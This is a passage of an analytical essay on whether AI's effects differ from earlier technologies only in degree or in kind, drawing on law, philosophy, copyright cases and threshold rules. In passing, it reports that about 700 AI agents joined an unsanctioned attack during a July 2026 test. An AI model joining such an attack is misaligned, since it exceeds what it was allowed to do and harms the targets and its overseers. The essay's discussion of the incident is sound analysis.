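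People have also long lived with things that act too fast to interrupt. Nobody can stop an explosion partway through, so the rules for dynamite cover who may buy it, how to store it and where everyone must stand before it goes off. Those rules exist to keep people from injuring one another, and a limit on automated trading has a similarly ordinary purpose. But office work hardly ever needed such rules, because people often had time to correct mistakes. If a clerk put the wrong cheques in the envelopes, a colleague could usually take them out before the afternoon post.

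## Could all of these still be changes of degree only?

A sceptic can cite many precedents besides dynamite. Blacklists shut workers out of whole trades long before hiring software did, theatres paid people to applaud, and the Stasi spied on an entire country. If every problem in AI ethics has a precedent like these, perhaps AI has only made old problems bigger. Sceptics defend that conclusion by denying different things.

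### The same principles, with larger numbers

The simplest argument for differences of degree only is that moral principles apply at any scale. A consequentialist who objects to one harm can object to a million of them by adding them up. A Kantian may think it wrong to deceive a customer because nobody can truly agree to a deal that the seller has lied about. That objection applies equally to one salesman and to 10,000 copies of an AI sales agent. Kant's test already involves large numbers, since people applying it imagine everyone acting as they do.

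This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks AI calls for a new basic moral principle. Nothing in hiring, surveillance, persuasion or trading seems to need one. Even Jonas's duty to preserve humanity doesn't depend on the growth of human power.

But applying a principle requires facts, and growth can change those facts. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of robots on pavements. A few are a nuisance, while enough of them can change the character of a neighbourhood where people like to walk. Even with a sound principle, a consequentialist who measured how much ten robots delay pedestrians and multiplied by a hundred might get the total delay about right but miss another type of effect, such as parents no longer letting their children walk to school.

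The Kantian has a similar difficulty, because his test applies to the principle behind an act, which can change as the act grows in scale. A detective who searches for a suspect's address is following a lead. If he records where everyone in the city goes, in case some of them become suspects, he is acting on a different principle, even though each entry resembles that first search. A Kantian can approve of the search and condemn the recording without changing his theory, but he then accepts that the recording is wrong for a reason that didn't apply to the search.

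The reply also proves too much, because it would apply equally to nuclear weapons. In 1945, the principle that it is wrong to kill civilians already covered dropping an atomic bomb on a city. Governments still had to create an inspection agency and a Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nobody had needed for ordinary bombs. A sceptic who said that nuclear weapons differed only in degree could have been right about the principle but given governments almost no guidance on what to do.

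### States and companies as earlier machines

People have also lived for centuries with artificial agents that act on a vast scale. The politics professor David Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, counts modern states and corporations among them. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man built out of people. Hobbes wanted it to work whether clever people or fools were in charge.

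Runciman adds that modern states and companies, unlike ancient ones, can be replicated. Much the same blueprint has worked in Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common. These organisations helped to produce the growth in wealth and life expectancy that he calls "the First Singularity", after futurists' name for the transformation they expect from AI.

A sceptic can add that armies and tax offices already rely on interchangeable staff, who follow a manual so that it doesn't matter which of them handles a case. Broadcasters have long sent millions of people the same message. Even rejection by every employer at once has a precedent, since a doctor struck off by the national regulator can't practise at any hospital in the country. People don't usually object to such uniformity, and are more likely to complain when two tax offices treat the same return differently.

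Calling these changes of degree is the best reply to claims that AI has new types of effect, since governments have always had many of the effects people attribute to AI. But it is a poor argument against new rules, because people added constitutions, audits, company law and rights of appeal to govern states and companies, instead of relying on the rules they had for individuals. A regulator that strikes off a doctor normally has to give reasons and hear her side. If ten firms buy the same screening software, they can exclude someone from a trade almost as thoroughly, but none of them has to explain why the other nine also rejected her.

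Copies of an AI agent also tend to improvise alike, which Runciman's organisations do not. He points out that no two states or corporations are identical, so they spread a form of organisation and not a way of behaving. Two branches of a bank may share a manual, but it covers only the situations its writers thought of, and the staff of each branch improvise the rest in their own way. Sumner could correct his copies of Claude with a single new rule because they tended to improvise alike, whereas another manager might have had a word with one careless engineer.

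Hobbes's machine also has living parts that, as Runciman puts it, join in willingly, so they can stop, as the soldiers in Moscow did in 1991. Runciman writes that states and corporations have never entirely escaped their human make-up and that thinking machines may change this, so he doesn't conclude that AI is only more of the same.

Cost is another difference. A competent civil service takes decades to build, whereas Sumner could run a copy of Claude for about $230 a day. The people who gain the power to act on a large scale will include fraudsters, but also tenants who can finally answer every letter from a landlord with a large legal department. Rules that assume only big organisations can do things in bulk will fit less well than they did.

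### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that AI methods can improve quickly while the use of AI products grows slowly, because companies have to reorganise work and people have to change their habits. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates what the methods can do from the products people build with them, and both from how much people use those products.

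Factory owners got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Generative AI seemed to spread much faster, since 40% of American adults were using it by August 2024. But most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published more recent evidence about programmers, whose work AI does unusually well, in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led them to write eight times as many lines of code but release only 30% more software. New York requires companies that announce mass layoffs to state whether AI played a part. By late May only one had said yes, and that company accounted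 for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs.

Companies fill in those forms themselves, and employers can also cut jobs by hiring fewer people. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by arguing that AI speeds up coding, but people still have to decide what to build and answer for the result.

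A technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, though, and still differ from earlier ones in more than degree. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they write that the internet "created entirely new classes of attacks", such as worms that spread through networks. So their argument allows for new types of effect and for many new rules.

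Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose what they call extraordinary interventions. These tend to restrict people before there is evidence of harm, put the burden on companies that aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by paying people to report security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully.

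One of their examples is a change that stayed a matter of degree. For years, automatic tools have found flaws in software at a scale that no person can match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers. But defenders used them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools ended up improving security and nobody needed to restrict them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the same essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, which limits the argument from slow adoption. Slow adoption gives people time to prepare for AI in hiring or policing, where somebody has to buy a system, fit it into existing procedures and train staff. It gives them much less time to prepare for fraud or a covert propaganda campaign.

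Adoption can also be quick when the product is already in place. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which defends efforts to foresee the ethical problems of new technology, points out that companies can add a new model to existing software with an ordinary update. By 2010, Facebook could take research on predicting clicks from a conference to 700 million users within months. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people don't necessarily use a product once it is available, and that they need time to learn what it is good for. This is true of a product people haven't used before, but if hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot, its developer can change overnight how it persuades them, without their having to learn anything.

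Time to adapt also helps only if people use it. The same essay argues that machine-learning systems have done less discriminatory harm than many experts feared because researchers exposed the danger early, proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. Someone who looked only at the outcome might think the warnings had been exaggerated.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new trading curbs after the 2010 crash as a good example of regulation catching up. Regulators acted within weeks of the crash. Acting afterwards was good enough because prices had recovered within minutes, but a society can't learn this way from a first accident it can't reverse.

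Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly kept to their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan said the framework was still correct and useful. His summary for AI as Normal Technology adds the condition "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He said he was not losing sleep over that. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, introduces his view as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for people to have a road map.

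Other events of 2026 fit the argument less well. Anthropic reports that within months its agents came to work far more hours than its staff. This is only one company, and an AI developer has strong reasons to adopt AI early, but it shows that an organisation can reorganise itself in months. The attack that about 700 agents joined in July took place during a test, so no customer had to adopt anything first.

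Narayanan and Kapoor also expect software teams to keep checking what they deliver, because the teams are accountable for it. They think stories about badly supervised agents make the news because such carelessness is unusual. But at the company He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that nobody has good data on how common poor supervision is across the economy.

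### The law of the horse

The legal version of the sceptical reply is that general rules can cover new technology. The federal judge Frank Easterbrook made the best-known case for it in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Many lawsuits concern people who sell horses, race them or are kicked by them, but he thought a course on horse law would be shallow. Students would learn more from studying the general law of contracts and injuries, and he thought the same was true of the internet. He also warned that legislators often make mistakes, especially about fast-changing technology.

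Even he thought general principles left some new rules to write. His proposals included making rules clearer and creating property rights where none existed, so that people could bargain over those rights.

The law professor Jack Goldsmith applied similar reasoning to national borders in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He argued that an online transaction is like any other between people in different countries, and that lawyers already had ways to decide whose law applies. David Post replied in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (2002) that scale matters. Those methods developed when most events affected only one country. If almost everything online has effects everywhere, letting each affected country apply its own law subjects the owner of a small website to every country's laws.

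Van der Linden (2012), in *Law in the Digital Era*, reviewed their dispute using examples from copyright, privacy and freedom of expression. She concluded that scale does matter and that old legal solutions need to be reconsidered.

In practice, Goldsmith's side has done better than Post's argument would suggest. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and websites now routinely block visitors from particular countries. Small publishers mostly ignore foreign law and get away with it because, as Goldsmith had pointed out, foreign courts can't easily reach people who have no property in their territory. But this means the difficulty of enforcement protects them, rather than the rule itself. If enforcement became as easy as tracking a phone, Post's objection would be much stronger.

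In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a broader defence of the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. He says people tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with novels, comic books, radio and video games. Members of the US Congress introduced more than 150 bills on AI in a single two-year term. Dickinson argues that legislators can't know enough to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, that large companies shape such rules to suit themselves, and that agencies then find the rules hard to update. He allows that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but thinks that general rules on injuries, contracts and crime can usually handle new technologies.

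This works well when someone has suffered a definite injury and knows who caused it, but badly when no single person causes the harm. The passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed didn't need a law about chatbots. Similarly, if a video doorbell films a neighbour's garden, the neighbour can complain about its owner. But McKenna and Hartzog warn that even a fairly modest number of always-on doorbells with facial recognition could nearly eliminate anonymity in places the public can see. A passer-by would probably have no one to sue for that, since each owner has only watched the street outside his own house.

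So the common law is good evidence that some new technologies don't need a new sort of rule, but it can't show that none do.

### Teaching children and training models

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco tested this reply in the same week. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued companies that had copied their books without permission in order to train language models. American copyright law allows some copying as "fair use", and judges must consider several factors in deciding what is fair, including how the copying affects the market for the original work.

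The writers suing Anthropic complained that its models would lead to an explosion of competing books. Judge William Alsup replied that they could say the same about "training schoolchildren to write well". He reasoned that copyright doesn't protect writers from that sort of competition, and ruled that the training was fair use.

Judge Vince Chhabria thought this was a bad analogy. He wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product with which one person can generate "countless competing works" in very little time. Even if the new books copied no sentences from the old ones, he thought, they could dilute the market and give people less reason to write. He doubted that this would hurt Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which is on many people's reading lists, but thought it would affect lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson.

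Meta won anyway, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Chhabria stressed that his decision affected only the 13 authors in the case, and he expected training models on books without permission to be illegal in many circumstances. The disagreement over the analogy therefore did not affect who won in June 2025, but it could decide a later case in which authors bring better evidence.

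On Alsup's view, competition from new writers doesn't count as a harm in copyright law, however much of it there is. For Chhabria, the amount matters because copyright exists to encourage people to write. He needed no new principle or rule to say so, since the fair-use statute already mentions effects on the market, and in 1994 the Supreme Court had told judges to consider what would happen if a practice became widespread. His opinion shows how a general rule can take account of scale. However, the two judges applied that rule in the same week and reached opposite views of the same harm, largely because they chose different comparisons, as Johnson had said people must when they reason about email.

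Chhabria had the stronger argument about teaching. A child takes years to learn to write and then produces books at the speed of one person, whereas thousands of customers can use copies of a trained model at once. But he may have been wrong about the market. Cheap books have to attract readers before they can take sales from anyone, just as cheap propaganda has to attract an audience, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the books would.

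Scale also affects what companies could do instead of copying without permission. The authors said the companies could have bought licences. McKenna and Hartzog point out that a leading model needs trillions of tokens, the small pieces developers divide text into, and that training is "basically worthless" below some massive scale. A licensing system that works for an anthology of fifty stories may not work at that scale. They add that this doesn't settle whether the copying is fair, and neither judge counted the loss of fees for training licences as a harm.

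Alsup did rule against Anthropic on one point, holding that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use. The ordinary rule against piracy worked even at that scale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a dispute about song lyrics, holding that a model that has memorised lyrics contains copies of them. The comparison with teaching fails there for a reason unrelated to scale, because a child who knows a song by heart hasn't made an unlawful copy. Dozens of suits over generative AI and copyright were pending by March 2026, according to McKenna and Hartzog, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another.

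### Two ways to be wrong

People who are too quick to call something new may discard norms that have long been useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two American examples from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made any distribution of bomb-making instructions on the internet a crime. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, which was wrong long before the internet. The government also restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

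People who deny that anything is new have a different problem, because many of their remedies deal with one injury at a time. McKenna and Hartzog argue that lawsuits that compensate individuals are unlikely to address harms that emerge only above a certain scale. If Chhabria is right about dilution, a biographer could lose much of her income without being able to point to any book that copied hers.

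One natural response is to prefer whichever mistake is easier to undo. The courts and the executive branch eventually lifted the restrictions on encryption, though Dickinson would point out that a rule is harder to repeal once large companies benefit from it. Waiting is often safe when the loss is money. Three years after LaMacchia went free, for example, Congress closed the gap his case had exposed. Waiting is riskier with information. If face-recognising doorbells became common, a later law could make their owners delete the recordings, but people would still know what they had learned from them.

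## How could one tell where a change of degree becomes a change in kind?

Suppose face-recognising doorbells gradually spread through a city until nobody can cross it unidentified. Together, ten thousand doorbells have turned an anonymous place into a monitored one, even though adding one more to a street never does. So a change can be one of kind even if no single step makes the difference.

This reasoning is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never makes it one. If we repeat that step a million times, it seems that a million grains aren't a heap either.

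The premise that one grain never makes the difference can also be applied in reverse. Taking a grain from a heap would always leave a heap, so a person who started with a million grains could remove them one at a time until a single grain counted as a heap. Since the premise leads to opposite conclusions, it can't be entirely true. Philosophers disagree about why. Timothy Williamson thinks a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can know. Others think the premise is very nearly true of each grain, but that the tiny errors add up over a million of them. On either view, many small steps can make a difference even though nobody can point to a single step that did.

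The lack of a sharp boundary neither rules out a change in kind nor shows that one has happened. Height varies gradually, for example, and short and tall people differ only in degree. Someone who claims that mass surveillance is a new kind of problem therefore doesn't have to say which camera made it new, but does need other evidence.

### Drawing a line anyway

Rules often need an exact line even when the facts don't supply one. Most countries set the voting age at 18, but Austria sets it at 16. The exact age is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody suddenly becomes wiser on a birthday, but it should fall within a certain range, because hardly any five-year-olds could vote sensibly and there is no good reason to exclude people of forty. An age limit also works better than a test of each person's political maturity, because anyone can check a date of birth, while a test can be abused. Officials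 in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

Another advantage of the voting age is that nearly everyone below it will eventually reach it. A line that permanently excludes the same people needs a stronger justification. Lines that apply to companies have a different weakness, since a company may deliberately stay just below one.

Without a fixed line, people may compare each step only with the one before, and can then repeat the sorites mistake in practice. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog et al., 2024) argues that this happens in privacy law when people get used to each small intrusion and the legal standard moves with them. Bankston and Soltani's cost rule has the same weakness.

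Four tests can help identify a change in kind: whether a new effect has appeared, whether an act has lost the difficulty or expense that a rule relied on, whether more of the old remedy would be enough, and whether growth has begun to sustain itself. None can show that an act is wrong for a new reason.

### Does counting single cases miss something?

One way to look for a new effect is to list everything that one instance of an act does, multiply by the number of instances, and check whether any of the actual result is missing. In the ten-firm example, the total number of wrongful rejections is the same whether or not the firms share their software, so it doesn't show whether every firm rejects the same people.

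Social networks are another example. McKenna and Hartzog point out that above a certain size, people join a network mainly because of who else is on it. That makes it hard to leave, as many users of Twitter (now X) found when they looked for a replacement. Fifty friends on a small forum can agree to move somewhere else, but a person who leaves a network of hundreds of millions can't take everyone she follows with her. A regulator who added up individual users' complaints about the service would miss how hard it is for them to leave.

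Whether a change of degree counts as a change in kind depends on how people describe its effects. A traffic jam can be described as a new effect, since one car on an empty road delays nobody, or as the sum of the delays each extra car causes to those behind it, which grow as the road fills. Any harm can be made to seem familiar by describing it as a loss of welfare, or new by describing it in enough detail. It is more useful to start from the categories that existing rules and complaints use, and ask whether they cover what has happened.

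Some new effects of scale don't matter ethically. A crowd of 50,000 can do a Mexican wave, which no spectator can do alone, but it doesn't need regulation.

### Did the rule rely on a cost that has gone?

The second test is whether a presupposition has failed, for example because an expense, delay or effort has disappeared. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such obstacles latent structural constraints. They are by-products of the way things are, unlike explicit constraints such as a fence, which somebody builds to keep people out. One of his examples is American court records, which can run to thousands of pages for a single case and may include someone's social security number. The records were public, but a stranger who wanted the number had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and search them by hand. When courts put searchable records online, people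 lost that protection although the law had not changed. Surden compares such a loss to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature chose it.

He says this sort of protection can disappear suddenly, even if the costs behind it fall gradually. Suppose a fraudster can make $5 from a court file, a search costs him $200, and the cost halves every year. After five years a search still costs $6.25, so he leaves the files alone. A year later it costs about $3, and he has a reason to search every file in the country. Real fraudsters differ in skill and in what they can earn, so the change would be less abrupt, but it could still be much faster than the fall in cost.

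Surden suggests asking which practical obstacle a technology reduces, what unwanted behaviour that obstacle has been preventing, and how else society could prevent that behaviour while still allowing the technology's other uses.

In *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1996) had applied similar reasoning to the US Constitution. He discusses *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which federal agents had tapped telephone lines without entering the suspects' property. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply, because it was about trespass. In Lessig's summary, Justice Louis Brandeis argued in dissent that the amendment had covered trespass because the state once had no other effective way to intrude on private life. Wiretapping gave it another way, so judges now had to forbid more than trespass to protect the same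 privacy. Lessig calls this method translation, because a translator changes the words to keep the meaning. The Supreme Court adopted Brandeis's view in 1967.

Taft and Brandeis were partly answering different questions. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) separate doubts about whether a law applies to a new technology from doubts about whether the law can still achieve its aim. Taft dealt with whether the amendment applied, while Brandeis also asked what would be left of privacy if it didn't. When something becomes easier to do, people can doubt that a law still achieves its aim even if it clearly applies, as with the court records, which nobody doubted were public.

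But this test can show that a rule has lost its support without showing what the rule was for. Lessig imagines the FBI releasing a worm, a program that spreads itself across a network, to search people's computers for illegal copies of software. If it finds none, it deletes itself, and the owner never knows it was there. The framers of the Fourth Amendment opposed general searches, in which officers went through people's property without suspecting anyone in particular. Those searches disrupted innocent people's lives and let the state examine their belongings for no good reason. The worm examines everyone's files but disrupts nothing. In the eighteenth century nobody had to decide which of the two harms mattered, because a search caused both.

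Lessig expected judges to allow the worm, although he accepted that people would feel less secure if they knew the government might be watching. As he wrote about a similar case, "friction doesn't convert to a right", so somebody has to explain why people are entitled to a protection they once had only by accident. The decision on Chatrie's phone suggests that judges may be less permissive than he expected, since the justices counted collecting location data as a search even though it hadn't disturbed anyone.

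The practical difficulties that have disappeared also used to prevent harmless or useful activities. The difficulty of searching court files protected people from identity thieves, but it also made it hard for a researcher to find out whether a judge gave some groups longer sentences. Surden therefore recommends restricting only behaviour known to be harmful, instead of restoring the difficulty for every use.

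When technology makes something easier to do, that does not necessarily mean people have acquired a new right against it. Parker and Danks (2019) propose the idea of a "revealed right", which imposes duties on others only in certain technological conditions. On this view, people may always have had a right to anonymity in public, but nobody had to do anything to protect it until identifying strangers became easy. A new rule protecting anonymity would then rest on a right people already had.

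### Would more of the old remedy be enough?

The third test is to imagine ten times as many inspectors, judges or complaint forms. If they would solve the problem, the change is probably only one of degree. They wouldn't help, for example, when the harm is done before anyone can respond.

The right to delete personal data fails this test in some cases. Suppose a lender uses the records of a million people in one occupation to estimate the share of people in that occupation who repay their loans, and the true figure is about half. The estimate will usually be within 0.1 percentage points of the truth. If half of those people delete their records, the margin of error rises to about 0.14 points, and even if 99% do, it is only about one point, assuming that the people who delete their records are much like those who don't. The lender can therefore still use its estimate to judge everyone in that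 occupation, including the people who deleted their records.

Waldman (2022), in *Privacy's Rights Trap*, argues that individual rights don't address the social harms of the information economy. These rights leave people to protect their own privacy, which most can't do, and relying on them has crowded out more effective reforms in the past.

McKenna and Hartzog think class actions have a similar limit. Class actions work well for more of the same harm, but they don't necessarily help anyone outside the group that sues, such as a stranger whom the lender turns down. An injunction ordering the lender to change its methods might protect her too.

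McKenna and Hartzog note that the right response to billions of harmful acts also depends on whether there are a hundred culprits or a million. If there are a hundred, prosecutors may be able to use ordinary law against each of them, and the old remedy works despite the number of acts.

A remedy that fails at a large scale may never have worked at a small one. If people ignored privacy notices even when there were only a few to read, the failure of notices today doesn't show that scale caused the problem. This test therefore needs evidence that the remedy used to work.

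Almost any remedy would work with unlimited money. Junk mail, for example, would be no trouble if everyone employed a clerk to sort their inbox. So the test has to be whether more of the remedy would work at a price people would accept. But that price depends partly on things like clerks' wages, which have nothing to do with whether the wrong has changed.

### Does the growth sustain itself?

The fourth test concerns events that cause more events of the same sort. Suppose a fraudster takes over someone's messaging account and has an AI system ask the victim's 100 contacts to follow a link. Anyone who follows it loses their account too, and the system then writes to their contacts. If each theft leads to R more on average, the first theft is followed by an average of R thefts in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average total, including the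 first theft, is 1/(1 − R).

| Share of contacts who follow the link | R | Average total of stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1% or more | 1 or more | No finite average |

Raising the success rate from 0.5% to 0.8% adds three stolen accounts to the average outbreak. Raising it from 0.9% to 0.99%, a much smaller improvement, adds 90. Above 1%, the thefts can keep multiplying until the fraudster starts to run out of new victims. Even then, if each stolen account leads to 1.1 more on average and each contact decides independently, about four in five outbreaks end early by chance, but the rest can become enormous.

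A small increase in persuasiveness could therefore matter a lot, even if it seems trivial in a single conversation. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group to distinguish reliably between success rates of 0.9% and 1.1%. Speed can also raise R, because a faster system sends more messages before the owner gets the account locked.

The calculation also suggests that the messaging company doesn't have to prevent every theft. Keeping R below 1 is enough to stop the thefts from multiplying, much as herd immunity doesn't require everyone to be immune. In 2019, for example, WhatsApp cut the number of chats a user could forward a message to at once from 20 to five, which made all messages spread less easily without banning any.

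Small errors in measuring R matter most when R is close to 1. If the best estimate is 0.95 and it could be wrong by 0.05 either way, the average total could be as low as ten accounts or have no finite value. An average R can also hide a dangerous group. Suppose half of the users have an R of 0.3, the other half have an R of 1.5, and the two halves never write to each other. The average is 0.9, which is below 1, but thefts in the second half can multiply until the fraudster runs short of victims.

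Rapid growth isn't enough evidence of feedback either. Anthropic's agents worked far more hours in August 2026 than in March, but the company decides how many agents to run, so the increase could have come from its spending rather than from anything the agents did. Narayanan's exception for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves depends on feedback. To test for that feedback, researchers would need to measure how much further improvement each improvement causes, which is much harder than measuring how fast AI is getting better.

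### What a number in a law stands in for

Legislators sometimes choose a numerical threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. Every year, these platforms must assess whether they contribute to dangers such as illegal content or harm to elections, and pay for an independent audit. A platform probably doesn't change in kind when it gains its 45-millionth user. The number is a proxy for influence over public life, and probably also for the ability to pay an auditor.

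The line is a rough substitute for both. A local platform used by everyone in Estonia would have about 1.4 million users, far below the line, yet it could be very important in Estonian politics. The line does cover Zalando, a website that sells clothes. Zalando argued in court that only about 30 million of its users counted, because the rest hadn't seen offers from outside sellers. It lost in September 2025 because it couldn't separate those 30 million from its total of about 83 million.

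The EU's AI Act uses computing power instead. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or ten million billion billion. McKenna and Hartzog cite the Act as a law that explicitly considers scale, because it defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale" through the products that other companies build on a model. Computing power is an indirect measure of danger, since it only approximates what a model can do, which only approximates how dangerous the model is. If developers find ways to train models with fewer calculations, an equally capable model could fall below the line. It therefore seems sensible that the Act lets companies argue that a model above the line doesn't pose such a risk, and lets the European Commission add models below it.

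The seven days in *Carpenter* were a similar substitute, for how much of someone's life the phone records revealed.

A legal threshold is therefore poor evidence of a change in kind at that point. It may only mark the size at which an audit becomes worth its cost, just as the guard on the machine became worth buying once there were enough runs.

### Jumps that come from the measure

An apparent jump can also come from the measurement. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) listed abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, that seemed to appear abruptly as models got larger. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Some tests gave no credit unless the whole answer was right, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer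 right, raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from about 11% to 60%.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If only completely correct answers count, a model that steadily gets better at predicting single digits will score almost nothing for a long time, and then its score will rise very quickly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the improvement looked much smoother. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition systems by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

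Researchers later defended some of the jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on certain tasks until their general skill at predicting text reached a particular level. Other researchers pointed out that the harsh score is sometimes the one that matters. If an agent gets nine digits of a ten-digit account number right, the payment still doesn't reach the right person. So the agent can become useful to a bank quite suddenly, even if its skill improved gradually.

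A smooth measure can also hide a real change, as the count of wrongful rejections does in the ten-firm example. Infrequent measurement can make steady growth look like a leap, as it would if a city counted its cameras only once every ten years. Someone who thinks they have found a change in kind should therefore check whether it shows up on more than one measure and, if it doesn't, explain why the measure that shows it is the important one.

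### Too early or too late

All four tests are easier to apply after the change than before it, but by then people may depend too much on the technology to give it up. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). McKenna and Hartzog mention a comparison with an avocado, which is unripe for days and then suddenly past its best. They think facial recognition is still in the brief period when a ban would be manageable, and that a ban becomes more disruptive as more people use the technology to unlock their phones and check in for flights.

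Lawmakers who can't predict a technology's effects still have to decide whether to allow it in the meantime. Crootof and Ard point out that this decision affects who will have to campaign for a change later. If lawmakers allow the technology, the people it harms must organise against it, and if they restrict it, the people who would profit must organise to lift the restriction. A few companies with a great deal at stake can usually organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. This suggests that an overly permissive rule will often last longer than an overly strict one, though large companies sometimes benefit from strict rules and defend them.

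Collingridge had little confidence in better forecasting. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily reverse if they turned out badly. However, there are warning signs before some changes.

Falling costs are the easiest change to foresee. Surden's essay used unauthorised DNA sequencing as an example of something that only its expense prevented. Sequencing a whole human genome cost millions of dollars in 2007 and now costs a few hundred. Congress banned health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes in 2008, when sequencing a genome still cost around a million dollars. The law doesn't cover life insurance, and it wasn't pure foresight, since cheaper tests for single genes were already common. But it shows that legislators can replace the protection a high cost provides before that cost has completely gone.

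Feedback can give a warning too, because outbreaks get larger and longer as R approaches 1. If the average stolen account used to lead to two thefts in total, counting the first, and now leads to ten, R has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, even though every outbreak so far has ended by itself. Ecologists look for a similar sign, called critical slowing down: a lake or fishery close to collapse may take longer to recover from small disturbances. Likewise, a burst of 1,000 thefts would shrink to fewer than ten per round after seven rounds if R were 0.5, but it would take 44 rounds at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

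These signs help only if R rises slowly enough for someone to notice them. If an update to the fraudster's AI system raised its success rate from 0.9% to 1.5% overnight, R would pass 1 before anyone had seen a longer outbreak. New types of effect may come without warning, because people don't know what to look for. Developers can look for them in large trials, but the harm may happen during the trial, as it did when about 700 agents joined an unsanctioned attack in July 2026.

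Lawmakers can at least decide in advance how to respond to the signs they know about. For example, a rule could require a messaging company to limit forwarding once the average stolen account led to a total of more than five thefts, when R would still be only 0.8. Someone outside the company would need to check the figures, because a company that wanted to avoid the limit would have a reason to underreport the thefts.
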